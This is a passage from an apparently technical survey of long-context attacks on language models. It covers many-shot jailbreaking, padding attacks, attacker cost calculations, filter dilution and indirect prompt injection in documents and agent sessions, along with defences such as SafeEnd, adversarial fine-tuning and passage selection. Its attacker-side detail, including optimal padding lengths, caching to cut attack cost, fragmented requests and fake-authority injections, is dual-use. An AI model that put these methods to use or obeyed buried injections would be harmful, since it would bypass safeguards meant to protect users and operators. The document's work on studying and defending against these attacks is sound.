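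| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 250 times |

If the exponent is small, raising the intercept can be a strong defence. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured how quickly shots reduced Llama 3.1 8B's resistance to insulting users, and the slope they found corresponds to an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, training that raised *C* by 20% would multiply the number of shots needed by about six.

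Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough to protect models with limited context windows, but they object that an attacker can lower it again by adding a second jailbreak. When they combined many-shot prompting with wording that pushes the model to begin its answer helpfully, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tested. If the exponent is small, this greatly reduces the number of shots an attacker needs, just as a small increase in *C* greatly raises it.

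### Where the law may stop

Anil and colleagues fitted the law to at most a few hundred shots. A million tokens would hold about 2,900 shots of 340 tokens, so the law has to be extrapolated over most of a current window. If *K* is higher than *T*, no number of shots is enough, and a longer window doesn't help the attacker. The team argues that an effective defence must either raise *K* or reduce the exponent.

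The success rate can also level off. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack on Llama 3.1 8B reached its highest success rate, 63.5%, at 64 shots, and adding more, up to 256, did not raise it. Qwen2.5 7B became steadily more vulnerable over the same range, with the success rate rising from 22% to 39.5%.

Filters limit success in another way, because the law describes only what the model is likely to write. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful answers, the attacker can succeed at most 5% of the time, however many shots the prompt contains. A filter that reads only the answer also costs less than one that inspects a long prompt. Checking a 1,000-token answer costs a hundredth of a cent at Haiku 5.5's price for short inputs, while reading a 500,000-token prompt costs 25 cents.

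*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and notes that most do not get past Anthropic's current filters. The exceptions include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for prompts that get past a filter.

### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery, the latter of whom also worked on the 2024 study, did flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. In half of the attacks, they replaced the model's speaker markers with invented ones. A provider can strip the real markers from a user's message, and an attacker would then have to use substitutes.

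At 48 shots, the original model responded appropriately to about 55% of the questions in one harmful set, and the trained model to 98%. On a set of harmless questions preceded by insulting answers, the share of appropriate responses rose from about 4% to at least 97% after training. The slope flattened on all four sets of test questions and disappeared on some.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented markers in their training data, but the length of the training attacks may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, so some test attacks were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful questions and 65 of insults, and tested on at most 48. Their result shows that training can work within the lengths it covers, but not that the protection extends to longer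 prompts.

On one set of questions, the slope was still negative after training. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work on these questions at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the 8,192-token window they used but 3% of a million-token window, and the prompt would cost 26 cents on Fable 5.2. They suggest training on longer attacks if necessary, which would take more computing power.

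The training had little effect on honest users. The trained model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn a new task from examples. However, in long, ordinary conversations, two other models acting as judges rated the original's replies better 53% of the time and the trained model's better about 20% of the time.

Stripping out the real markers also worked without any training. At 48 shots, the original Llama model then responded appropriately to at least 99% of questions in each of the three harmful sets. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small fails to recognize the invented markers as a conversation. Larger models may not have this limitation, since unfamiliar labels seemed, if anything, to help the attack on Claude 2.0.

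### Adding text after the attacker's prompt

A provider can also add its own text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues placed a warning before and after the user's message that the question might be a trick and that the model could refuse. On a set of harmful questions with 205 shots, this reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. In its post, Anthropic describes the defence as one of several methods that classify and modify prompts, but in the published experiment the researchers added the warning to every prompt, without using a classifier to select suspicious ones.

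The warning is about 100 tokens long, so at $8 per million tokens it would add 80 cents to the cost of a thousand requests, whether each contains ten shots or a thousand. The paper doesn't measure how the warning affects ordinary answers.

Another defence in the same experiment put 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, and the success rate fell only to 54%. The position of the examples may partly explain why it did not fall further. In May 2026 Chen and colleagues introduced SafeEnd, which adds a single harmful question and a refusal at the end of the prompt, after the attacker's question. The attack worked on Llama 58% of the time with this example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end.

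Chen and colleagues explain this with their fine-tuning analogy. Safety training has taught the model to refuse many different harmful requests in much the same way, so one clear refusal shifts its activations strongly, while each harmful example shifts them only slightly.

The table shows their results for many-shot attacks on HarmBench.

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
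| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper gives these as results for 32 shots. But in its description of longer attacks, Qwen starts at 22% and reaches 39.5% only as shots are added, so the undefended figures for the two small models may come from longer prompts. The defence has a large effect either way, and the effect held from 32 to 256 shots.

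SafeEnd also did better than two methods that retrain the model, under which attacks on Llama still succeeded 25% and 28% of the time. On one test, one of these methods, MUSE, raised the share of harmless questions that Llama refused from 9% to 28%, while SafeEnd raised it to 9.2%. But on another test, SafeEnd raised Qwen's wrongful refusals from 1.6% to 3.2%.

The main gap in the evidence is that Chen and colleagues did not test SafeEnd against an attacker who knows about it. They tested two attacks that adjust to the model's replies over several turns, Crescendo and X-Teaming. The success rate of both fell to zero on all four models, but neither was designed to get around SafeEnd. SafeEnd adds the same text to every prompt, so an attacker who learns the text can add it to prompts on an open-weight model and practise there. Chen and colleagues list tests with more adaptive attackers as future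 work.

The prompts were also short by current standards. Chen and colleagues list average lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens for various models, so it is unclear whether one refusal would still be enough after several hundred thousand tokens.

### Letting the model reason for longer

Models that reason before they answer can also resist many-shot attacks by reasoning more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested attacks of different lengths on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had to solve maths problems and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. The attack worked less often as the models used more computing power for reasoning, even though the researchers had not trained them against it. In many cases,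 the success rate approached zero.

It is harder to say what this means for harmful requests, because an answer to a question about an illegal act may be partly acceptable, whereas a maths answer is either right or wrong. In tests of a different attack, an automated attacker often reworded such requests so that answering them did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably prevent this.

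The extra reasoning also raises the attacker's costs. On Fable 5.2, 10,000 reasoning tokens cost as much as a 50,000-token prompt. Honest customers pay for the extra reasoning too, but they usually get better answers.

### Many-shot prompting on the models of 2026

By 2025, the attack already had a low success rate on large commercial models. It succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without SafeEnd, and at 256 shots the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were 10.7% and 12.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Claude 2.0, because the requests and the method of judging answers differed.

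The closest evidence on newer models comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested leading models for the research organization FAR.AI in June and July 2026. The study used 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques. One technique plants fake earlier turns in which the model appears to have complied. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. The study found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it found hundreds on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

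This makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that a plain many-shot prompt would reliably break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues did not test prompts with hundreds of shots, and an attack that worked on half of the requests would not have counted as universal. They also used the models through the companies' services, where filters may have stopped attacks that would have worked on the model alone. The results therefore can't show whether developers have reduced the exponent, raised the intercept or blocked the answers.

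Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks which disguise a request with fixed text transformations almost never worked on either model. But a single persuasive message succeeded on the first attempt 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

An open-weight model's only protection against an attacker is its training. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B complied with 40% to 75% of harmful requests. Training like Ackerman and Panickssery's could make such models more resistant to many-shot prompts, but as the two researchers point out, anyone with the model's files can also undo its safety training.

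## Experiments on harmless padding and the choice between length and repeated tries

An attacker can also fill a long prompt with harmless padding, such as essays or textbook passages. This has worked well on some small open-weight models, but length is rarely the only reason. The padding's topic, the position of the request and the prompt's other instructions also affect the result.

### Padding that has nothing to do with the request

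In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt had an instruction, then filler, then one of 50 harmful requests. They chose requests that the models refused when asked plainly.

Kim and colleagues began with ordinary many-shot prompts, filling the same 128,000 tokens with about 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Success depended mainly on prompt length, not the number of examples. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Essays, meaningless placeholder text and a single harmless example repeated hundreds of times also worked on Llama models. They concluded that context length is the main factor in whether such attacks succeed.

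However, most of their prompts began by telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. With an ordinary instruction instead, the attack largely failed, except near the maximum length. The filler therefore mostly strengthened a jailbreak that was already in the prompt.

Adding more filler did not always make attacks more successful. With question-and-answer filler, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again only near the maximum length. With essays, the first peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On Claude Fable 5.2, a 1,024-token prompt costs less than a cent and a 128,000-token prompt costs $1.02, so an attacker might do better to stop at the first peak.

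### Padding on the same topic

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench and had a small model write innocent passages on the topic of each one. Each prompt contained a request followed by its passages, with no instruction to ignore safety rules. The table shows the attack success rates and, for comparison, the team's results for many-shot prompting.

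| Model | Request alone | With padding | Many-shot prompting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

The gain on Gemini was about five requests out of 80. On Mistral, padding worked better than many-shot prompting, but sending the request alone worked better than either.

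When Shah and colleagues replaced the passages with unrelated web page code, the effect on Llama was much smaller. They suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while the model mostly ignores unrelated text. This result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' success with placeholder text, but the two experiments had different designs.

| | Kim and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
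|---|---|---|
| Position of the request | After the padding | Before the padding |
| Other instructions | Usually one suspending the safety rules | None that suspends the safety rules |
| Padding | Unrelated to the request | On the same topic, with web page code as a comparison |
| Test of success | A judge model decides whether the target went along with the request | A classifier decides whether the answer fulfils the request |

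Perhaps almost any filler can help when another instruction already pushes the model to comply, while a plain request needs padding on its own topic. Neither study tested this by combining its padding with the other's prompt design. How success is measured may also matter, because a model can go along with a request without giving a useful answer.

### When a model neither refuses nor helps

Shah and colleagues measured refusals and successes separately. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a standard refusal phrase, and as a success only if the classifier found that it did what the request asked. On Mistral, padding reduced refusals but also slightly reduced successes, because the model became less able to carry out the requests it answered.

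The position of the request affected both success and refusal rates. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, success on Llama was highest when the request was at the start and fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen refused least when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the padding, but success was also lowest there, apparently because the model had lost track of the request. A web-browsing agent running on GPT-4o was also easier to attack when the harmful goal was at the start of its prompt.

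One of the team's explanations is that safety training examples mostly pair a harmful request with an immediate refusal, so putting thousands of tokens between the two makes the situation unfamiliar to the model. They suggest that software for long documents should put the user's request at the end. This works if the document and the request arrive separately, but an attacker who pastes both into one message chooses the order.

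Very long padding can damage a model so much that it is of little use to an attacker, even if it refuses less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and in some tests 800,000. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, while its score on harmless tasks halved. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80%. At 200,000 tokens it was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the starting level according to the results section. An attacker would have gained little from the drop, because by then the agent scored zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate.

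Padding placed before the task damaged the agents' abilities less than padding placed after it. Shah and colleagues found that padding after the task worked best for getting past refusals.

### More tries or a longer prompt

An attacker with a fixed budget can send many short prompts or a few long ones. Shah and colleagues calculated which is better. If the budget is *B* tokens, the request takes *P* tokens and the padding takes *L*, the number of tries is

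*N* = *B* / (*P* + *L*)

They set *P* to 100, based on the usual length of a HarmBench request. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* tries fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The team estimated *p* for each request from 100 runs, applied the formula to each one and averaged the results. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best amount of padding was about 1,000 tokens per try, which allows nine tries. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000 per try, which allows five. Without padding, the same budgets would allow 100 and 500 tries, but some padding was better than none at every budget.

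Five tries with padding can beat 500 without it because some requests are much harder than others, and repetition hardly helps with the harder ones. If every request had the same 1% chance of success without padding, 500 tries would succeed 99% of the time. In one test in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which randomly changed the capitalization and individual characters of each request, about 11% of individual tries succeeded. If all requests had been equally hard, 100 tries at that rate should have broken practically every one, but they broke only 89%.

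*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes the same pattern with a mathematical model in which each request has its own level of difficulty. Biroli fitted it to results from up to 100 variations of each request on small open-weight models, and could then predict success rates at up to 10,000 variations. Each further try adds less to the success rate because the requests still unbroken are increasingly the hardest ones.

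The next table uses invented values of *p*. Half the requests are easy and half are hard, and padding makes both more likely to succeed. The last two columns give the share of all requests on which at least one try works.

| Prompt length | *p*, easy | *p*, hard | Budget of 10,000 tokens | Budget of 50,000 tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 tokens | 5% | 0.01% | 50% (100 tries) | 52% (500 tries) |
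| 1,000 tokens | 30% | 2% | 58% (10 tries) | 82% (50 tries) |
| 10,000 tokens | 60% | 30% | 45% (1 try) | 91% (5 tries) |

A hundred short tries already break almost all the easy requests, and another 400 achieve little. Padding helps because it gives the attacker a realistic chance on the hard requests. With the smaller budget, the longest prompt allows only one try, so a medium length is best. Using the short prompt's average *p*, 2.5%, in the formula would overstate the success rate for 100 tries as 92% instead of 50%.

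Shah and colleagues avoided that mistake, but they estimated *p* from 100 runs, which can miss requests that rarely succeed. A request that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 runs. Its estimated chance of success would then be zero, although 500 tries would produce at least one success 92% of the time. This error understates how well many short tries work and hardly affects a plan with only five. The advantage of padding at the larger budget may therefore be smaller than the team found.

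### What output and caching change

The budget in this calculation includes only the tokens the model reads. An attacker who uses a commercial model also pays for its answers, which reduces the price advantage of short prompts. On Fable 5.2, 50,000 input tokens cost 40 cents. A 500-token answer adds 2 cents to every try, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 10,000. A short try then costs about 2 cents and a long one 10 cents, so the long try is about five times as expensive, rather than 100 times as it would be if only input tokens were counted.

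Cached reads narrow the gap further. The table shows what 40 cents would buy on Fable 5.2, with the same invented values of *p*.

| Prompt | Tries | Requests broken |
|---|---:|---:|
| Request alone, 100 tokens | 19 | 31% |
| Request with padding, 10,000 tokens, no caching | 4 | 87% |
| Request with padding, 10,000 tokens, with caching | 13 | over 99% |

With caching, the first long try costs 12 cents and each later one costs 2.2 cents, only slightly more than a short try. Refusals are often shorter than 500 tokens, which would make failed short tries cheaper. Any reasoning before the answer would make both kinds of try more expensive.

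The last row is for an attacker who sends exactly the same prompt each time and relies on chance variation in the model's answers. Caching no longer helps if the attacker rewords the request or switches to a different one, because the request comes before the padding.

Putting the padding first would solve this. Sending 80 different requests behind the same 9,900 tokens of padding would cost about $1.92, including the answers, compared with $8 if each request came first. Padding first would give more successes per dollar unless it cut the success rate to less than about a quarter of the rate with the request first. But the same padding can't be on the topic of 80 unrelated requests, and Shah and colleagues found unrelated padding much less effective. The arrangement that makes the best use of caching is closer to Kim and colleagues' design, which mostly relied on an instruction to ignore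 the safety rules.

Shah and colleagues also leave out the cost of writing the padding, which they treat as a one-time expense that a small model can handle. That cost may matter to an attacker who wants one particular answer. If Fable 5.2 wrote the 10,000 tokens, they would cost 40 cents, as much as the whole budget in the example. Running a model on the attacker's own computer or copying text from public sources would be much cheaper. Padding related to the topic of a request is a one-time expense only if later requests are on the same topic.

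The best lengths also come from experiments on models that were small or old by 2026 standards. If padding does not raise *p* on a given model, the shortest prompt is best under the formula.

### Safety instructions that weaken with distance

Operators often add a safety instruction to the system prompt. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether padding weakens this defence on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and a harmful request wrapped in a known jailbreak. Without padding, the instruction cut the attack's success rate from 56% to about 36%. Its benefit shrank as the padding grew, until the model resisted less often with the instruction than without it.

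Moderate padding alone helped the defender, and only the longest padding clearly helped the attacker. Without a safety instruction, the model resisted 44.8% of attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens of padding and 35.9% with 65,536.

Lowet and Kurzeja compared the instruction with small additions to the model that they call constitutional adapters. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents showing an AI acting on the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. They also produced a similar set based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. They trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter. This removed much of what the model had learned about style and format and left mostly the effect of the principles.

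An adapter changes the model's internal activations at every token, either directly or through a small change to its weights, so padding can't move the defence further from the request. The adapters kept working as the padding grew, as did a simpler method that pushes the activations in a direction associated with refusal.

Without padding, the adapters that changed the weights cut the attack's success rate from 56% to below 2%. With those that changed activations directly, the success rate ranged from about 5% to 44% across training runs. Both kinds raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, and scores on coding and tool use fell.

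The padding results cover only one family of jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja left out the others because padding strongly affected them even on the undefended model, which made comparisons difficult. They also placed the instruction only before the padding. An instruction repeated after the user's message might have held up better, since in the many-shot experiments a refusal example worked best at the end of the prompt.

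### Filters that overlook a diluted request

Padding can also hide a request from a filter. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 open filter configurations on texts of 256 to 32,768 words and separated the effect of length from that of dilution. In one set of texts, they surrounded a harmful passage with Wikipedia articles, so that it made up a smaller share as the text grew. In the other, they repeated the passage to fill the whole text.

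Detection fell from 76% in the shortest texts to 25% in the longest with the Wikipedia padding, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, although length alone also had some effect. The filters differed widely. In the longest padded texts, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still caught 69% of the harmful passages, while WildGuard-7B caught almost none, down from 86% in the shortest.

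Chen, Wu and Hu improved detection by splitting long texts into pieces and checking each one, which requires no retraining. If the pieces don't overlap, the filter processes about the same number of tokens as before, apart from repeating its instructions for each piece.

### Refusal at long lengths on newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues placed 100 harmful requests at random points in books for *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (first published February 2026). Each prompt ended with a neutral question about the inserted text. The table shows how often some of the 15 models tested avoided fully answering the harmful request.

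| Model | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 96% | 95% |

Unrelated padding had almost no effect on most of these models, but it clearly affected Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the safe results may have occurred because the model didn't find the harmful request. GPT-oss-20b was almost perfectly safe in this test, but at 64,000 tokens it correctly handled only 75% of harmless requests hidden in the same way.

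The models were far more vulnerable when Fu and colleagues split each request into fragments that revealed its purpose only in combination. The average safe rate was 55% with no padding, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Splitting the request caused most of the drop in safety, and the first 16,000 tokens of padding caused nearly all the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted every intact request, but its safe rate on split requests was about 81% with no padding and 52% at 64,000 tokens. More reasoning helped, with GPT-oss-120b's safe rate at 64,000 tokens rising from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort.

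Reasoning can also help the attacker. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models solve long, harmless puzzles before reaching a harmful request, so that the models in effect produced the padding themselves. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini, 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% on Grok 3 Mini. In open-weight models, they found that the internal signal associated with refusal weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer. The attacker does not have to write the padding, but pays for the reasoning at the higher output price.

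Evidence from the second half of 2026 is thinner. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra worked through 50 cybersecurity tasks, either starting each phase afresh or carrying over the text from earlier phases. Carrying over the text lowered its rate of correct refusals by only 3.9 percentage points. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) suggests that existing long-context attacks may no longer work on leading models, but its experiments test a different attack.

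Some newer models refuse more often as prompts grow, even when nothing in them is harmful. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions that rest on a false assumption. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of them at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000, while Claude Sonnet 5 declined 79% at 512,000. A high refusal rate in a very long prompt may therefore mean that the model can no longer process the text reliably, in which case honest users with long documents will be refused too.

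## Experiments on instructions buried in documents and agent sessions

A buried injection reaches the model through text that someone other than the attacker asked it to read. Longer context windows help the attacker by letting agents read more outside text in each task. In controlled experiments, undefended models followed injections most of the time, and longer documents hardly changed that rate. However, several defences that worked on short texts failed on longer ones.

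### How a planted instruction reaches the model

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix bugs that users have reported. The agent calls a tool to fetch the reports, and its software copies them into the context window after the developer's request. One report contains an attacker's instruction. The model processes the request and reports as one sequence of tokens. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it writes a command for another tool, and the software runs that command with the developer's permissions.

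*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models against injections, describes a real attack in which someone gave a GitHub bug report a crafted title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

An injection can also outlast the task if the agent saves it to memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model and found that injected instructions saved to memory redirected 59–76% of the later decisions to which they applied.

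Since the victim pays for the tokens, the attacker's formula shrinks to

cost per success = *F* / (*ns*)

where *n* counts readings and *s* is the share of them in which the agent obeys. If the attacker spends $1,000, agents read the text 100,000 times and one reading in a thousand works, each success costs $10.

With longer windows, agents can read more outside text per task, which raises *n* (the exposure effect). More text also surrounds the buried instruction, which may raise or lower *s* (the dilution effect). If exposure makes *n* five times as large, the attack becomes cheaper unless dilution cuts *s* to a fifth of its original value or less.

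*F* is also higher for attackers who run an open-weight model to search automatically for the most effective wording. *FlashRT* (2026) shows that this search needs more memory as the context grows.

### How exposure adds up

A user cares about the chance that at least one text in a task carries a working injection. If each of *m* texts independently carries one with probability *q*, that chance is

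1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

The table uses an invented *q* of 0.1% and texts of 2,000 tokens each. The last column gives the victim's cost of reading them once at $8 per million tokens.

| Texts read | Total tokens | Chance of at least one working injection | Reading cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 20,000 | 1% | $0.16 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 5% | $0.80 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 39% | $8.00 |

On the open web, the average rate seems to be much lower than 0.1%. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases that suggest an injection. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. At that rate, 500 random pages would have a 0.4% chance of including an injection.

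Most of those injections would also fail. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing injections, the models obeyed 3.9% of the time when given plain text, and less often with other formats. Together, the two rates imply that an agent reading 500 random pages per task would obey an injection in roughly one task in 6,000. The true rate could be higher, because the search missed disguised wording and most other languages, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents.

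### How far to trust independence

Real injections are not independent. The 9,676 pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly a website). When Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites.

Clustering makes an agent less likely to encounter any injection during a task. Suppose the 500 texts come from ten sites with 50 pages each, and each site has a 0.1% chance of carrying a working injection on every page. The agent then has a 1% chance of encountering an injection, compared with 39% if the pages were independent, but if it does encounter one, it encounters 50. Shared templates have a similar effect, since an agent that ignores a wording once will probably ignore it again.

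But the formula can greatly understate the risk when an attacker targets particular users. To reach people who ask about a certain product, the attacker can write a text that ranks highly in searches for it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested how often planted texts reached the top five search results. The size of the collection made no visible difference, even between 36,000 documents and 8.8 million. The attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the query.

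The size of a collection therefore doesn't protect its users from one bad document among millions. A longer window may also help the attacker, because the software can give the model 50 search results instead of five. A planted text that ranks fortieth would then reach the model.

### The same attack in a longer document

The most direct test of dilution is in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). A model reviewed academic papers containing a hidden note that posed as a message from the conference organizers and instructed the model to give a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9. The researchers varied how much of the paper they supplied, while keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same. The only change they made to the task was to ask the model to judge the supplied sections.

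The table shows how often the attack worked on Llama 3.1 8B with no defence and with each of three defences. PromptLocate tries to find and remove injected text before the model reads it. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data.

| Text supplied | No defence | Task repeated after the text | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
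| Abstract | 92% | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |

The last row probably understates the effect, because in every column it equals the average of the study's four tasks, which are reviewing papers, screening résumés, reviewing code and summarizing emails. For paper review alone, the main results are 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate.

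MetaSecAlign's resistance comes from training, so robustness trained into a model can also weaken as documents grow. Chen, Peng and colleagues explain that its training examples placed injections only at the beginning or end of the data, which is one possible reason for the weakening. The result applies to a single small model, and Liu and colleagues caution that it may not hold for the stronger 70B version.

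Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, made a similar comparison with 694 questions. Each question came with a short passage containing the answer and a long version averaging 4,032 words. They made the long version by keeping the sentence with the answer and having a model write more text on the same topic around it. The table shows average success rates for five kinds of injection.

| Model | No defence, short | No defence, long | Question repeated, short | Question repeated, long |
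|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 87% | 62% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 76% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

Without a defence, passage length had little effect on the attack's success rate, and whether it raised or lowered the rate varied by model. A warning before the text not to follow instructions in it was much less effective in long passages, where the attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 43% in short ones. Another defence, repeating the user's question after the text, worked slightly better in long passages than in short ones.

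This fits the finding on many-shot prompting that a defender's text works best at the end. But repeating the task hardly helped at any length in LongPIBench, perhaps because the attacks were different. Most of the injections in the question-answering test gave the model an unrelated task, such as writing an advertisement, so a reminder of the real question helped the model resist them. The fake message from the organizers asked for a particular result on the real task, and a reminder to review the paper doesn't conflict with that request.

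Other evidence on length is weaker. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared 15 files in coding projects and found that attacks on GPT-5.4 worked slightly less often in longer files. The correlation was −0.34, which could easily be chance with so few files. In *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the attacker split the instruction into pieces and added 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler. Success peaked at 8,000 tokens.

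All these texts are short compared with a million-token window. The long passages in the question-answering test would fill about half a percent of one, and the longest documents in LongPIBench ran to tens of thousands of tokens, so it is unclear whether defences keep weakening at greater lengths. But newer models are still vulnerable at the lengths tested. Averaged over the four LongPIBench tasks, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time with the fake authority message and 8% of the time without it.

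### Early or late in the text

Liu and colleagues also tested the injection at different positions in the documents. In code reviews, it worked 53% of the time on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. In emails, the rates were 62%, 71% and 70%, but with 100 documents per task, those differences could be due to chance. In résumé screening, the attack always worked, so those results can't show whether position matters.

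An experiment on agents found the opposite pattern. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed an injection in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result that GPT-4o-mini received. It worked in 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% of trials, with 20 trials at each position. The two zeros mean little, because the tasks did not normally need four or five tool results.

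The two results may be compatible. A model reviewing a document reads all of it before it answers, so an instruction near the end is still recent. An agent acts between tool results, and by the third result it may have finished most of its task. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and neither shows what happens in a session with hundreds of tool results.

### Checking long documents or reading less of them

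Liu and colleagues tested nine injection detectors, and most either flagged almost everything or missed almost everything. On academic papers, DataSentinel flagged every document, including the harmless ones, while a detector based on the language model DeBERTa flagged none. PIShield raised no false alarms but missed 34% of the poisoned papers and 85% of the poisoned emails.

Splitting documents into smaller pieces reduced missed injections but caused many more false alarms. The exposure formula helps explain the false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 33% of harmless 40-piece documents. A detector for million-token sessions would need a very low false-alarm rate per piece.

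Phan and colleagues propose a method, MINE, that reduces what the model reads. It splits the retrieved text into short passages and keeps those most relevant to the user's question and most similar to one another. For example, it would probably discard an advertisement hidden in an article about architecture. In long documents, MINE cut the average success rate of the five injections to between 0.4% and 1.6%, depending on the model.

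MINE was also faster than a trained detector, which had to read the whole text first. On long documents without an injection, answering took 0.8 seconds with MINE and 2.1 seconds with the detector, a delay that honest users would notice on every request.

An attacker who knows the method can write injections on the same topic as the question. When Phan and colleagues placed two such passages in each document, the attack worked 4.8% of the time in short documents and 23.2% in long ones. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 65%. The method was set to keep five passages from a short document and 40 from a long one, which may explain part of the increase in successful attacks. Selecting passages is also harder in tasks such as code review, where the agent may need the whole file.

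### What a malicious bug report costs

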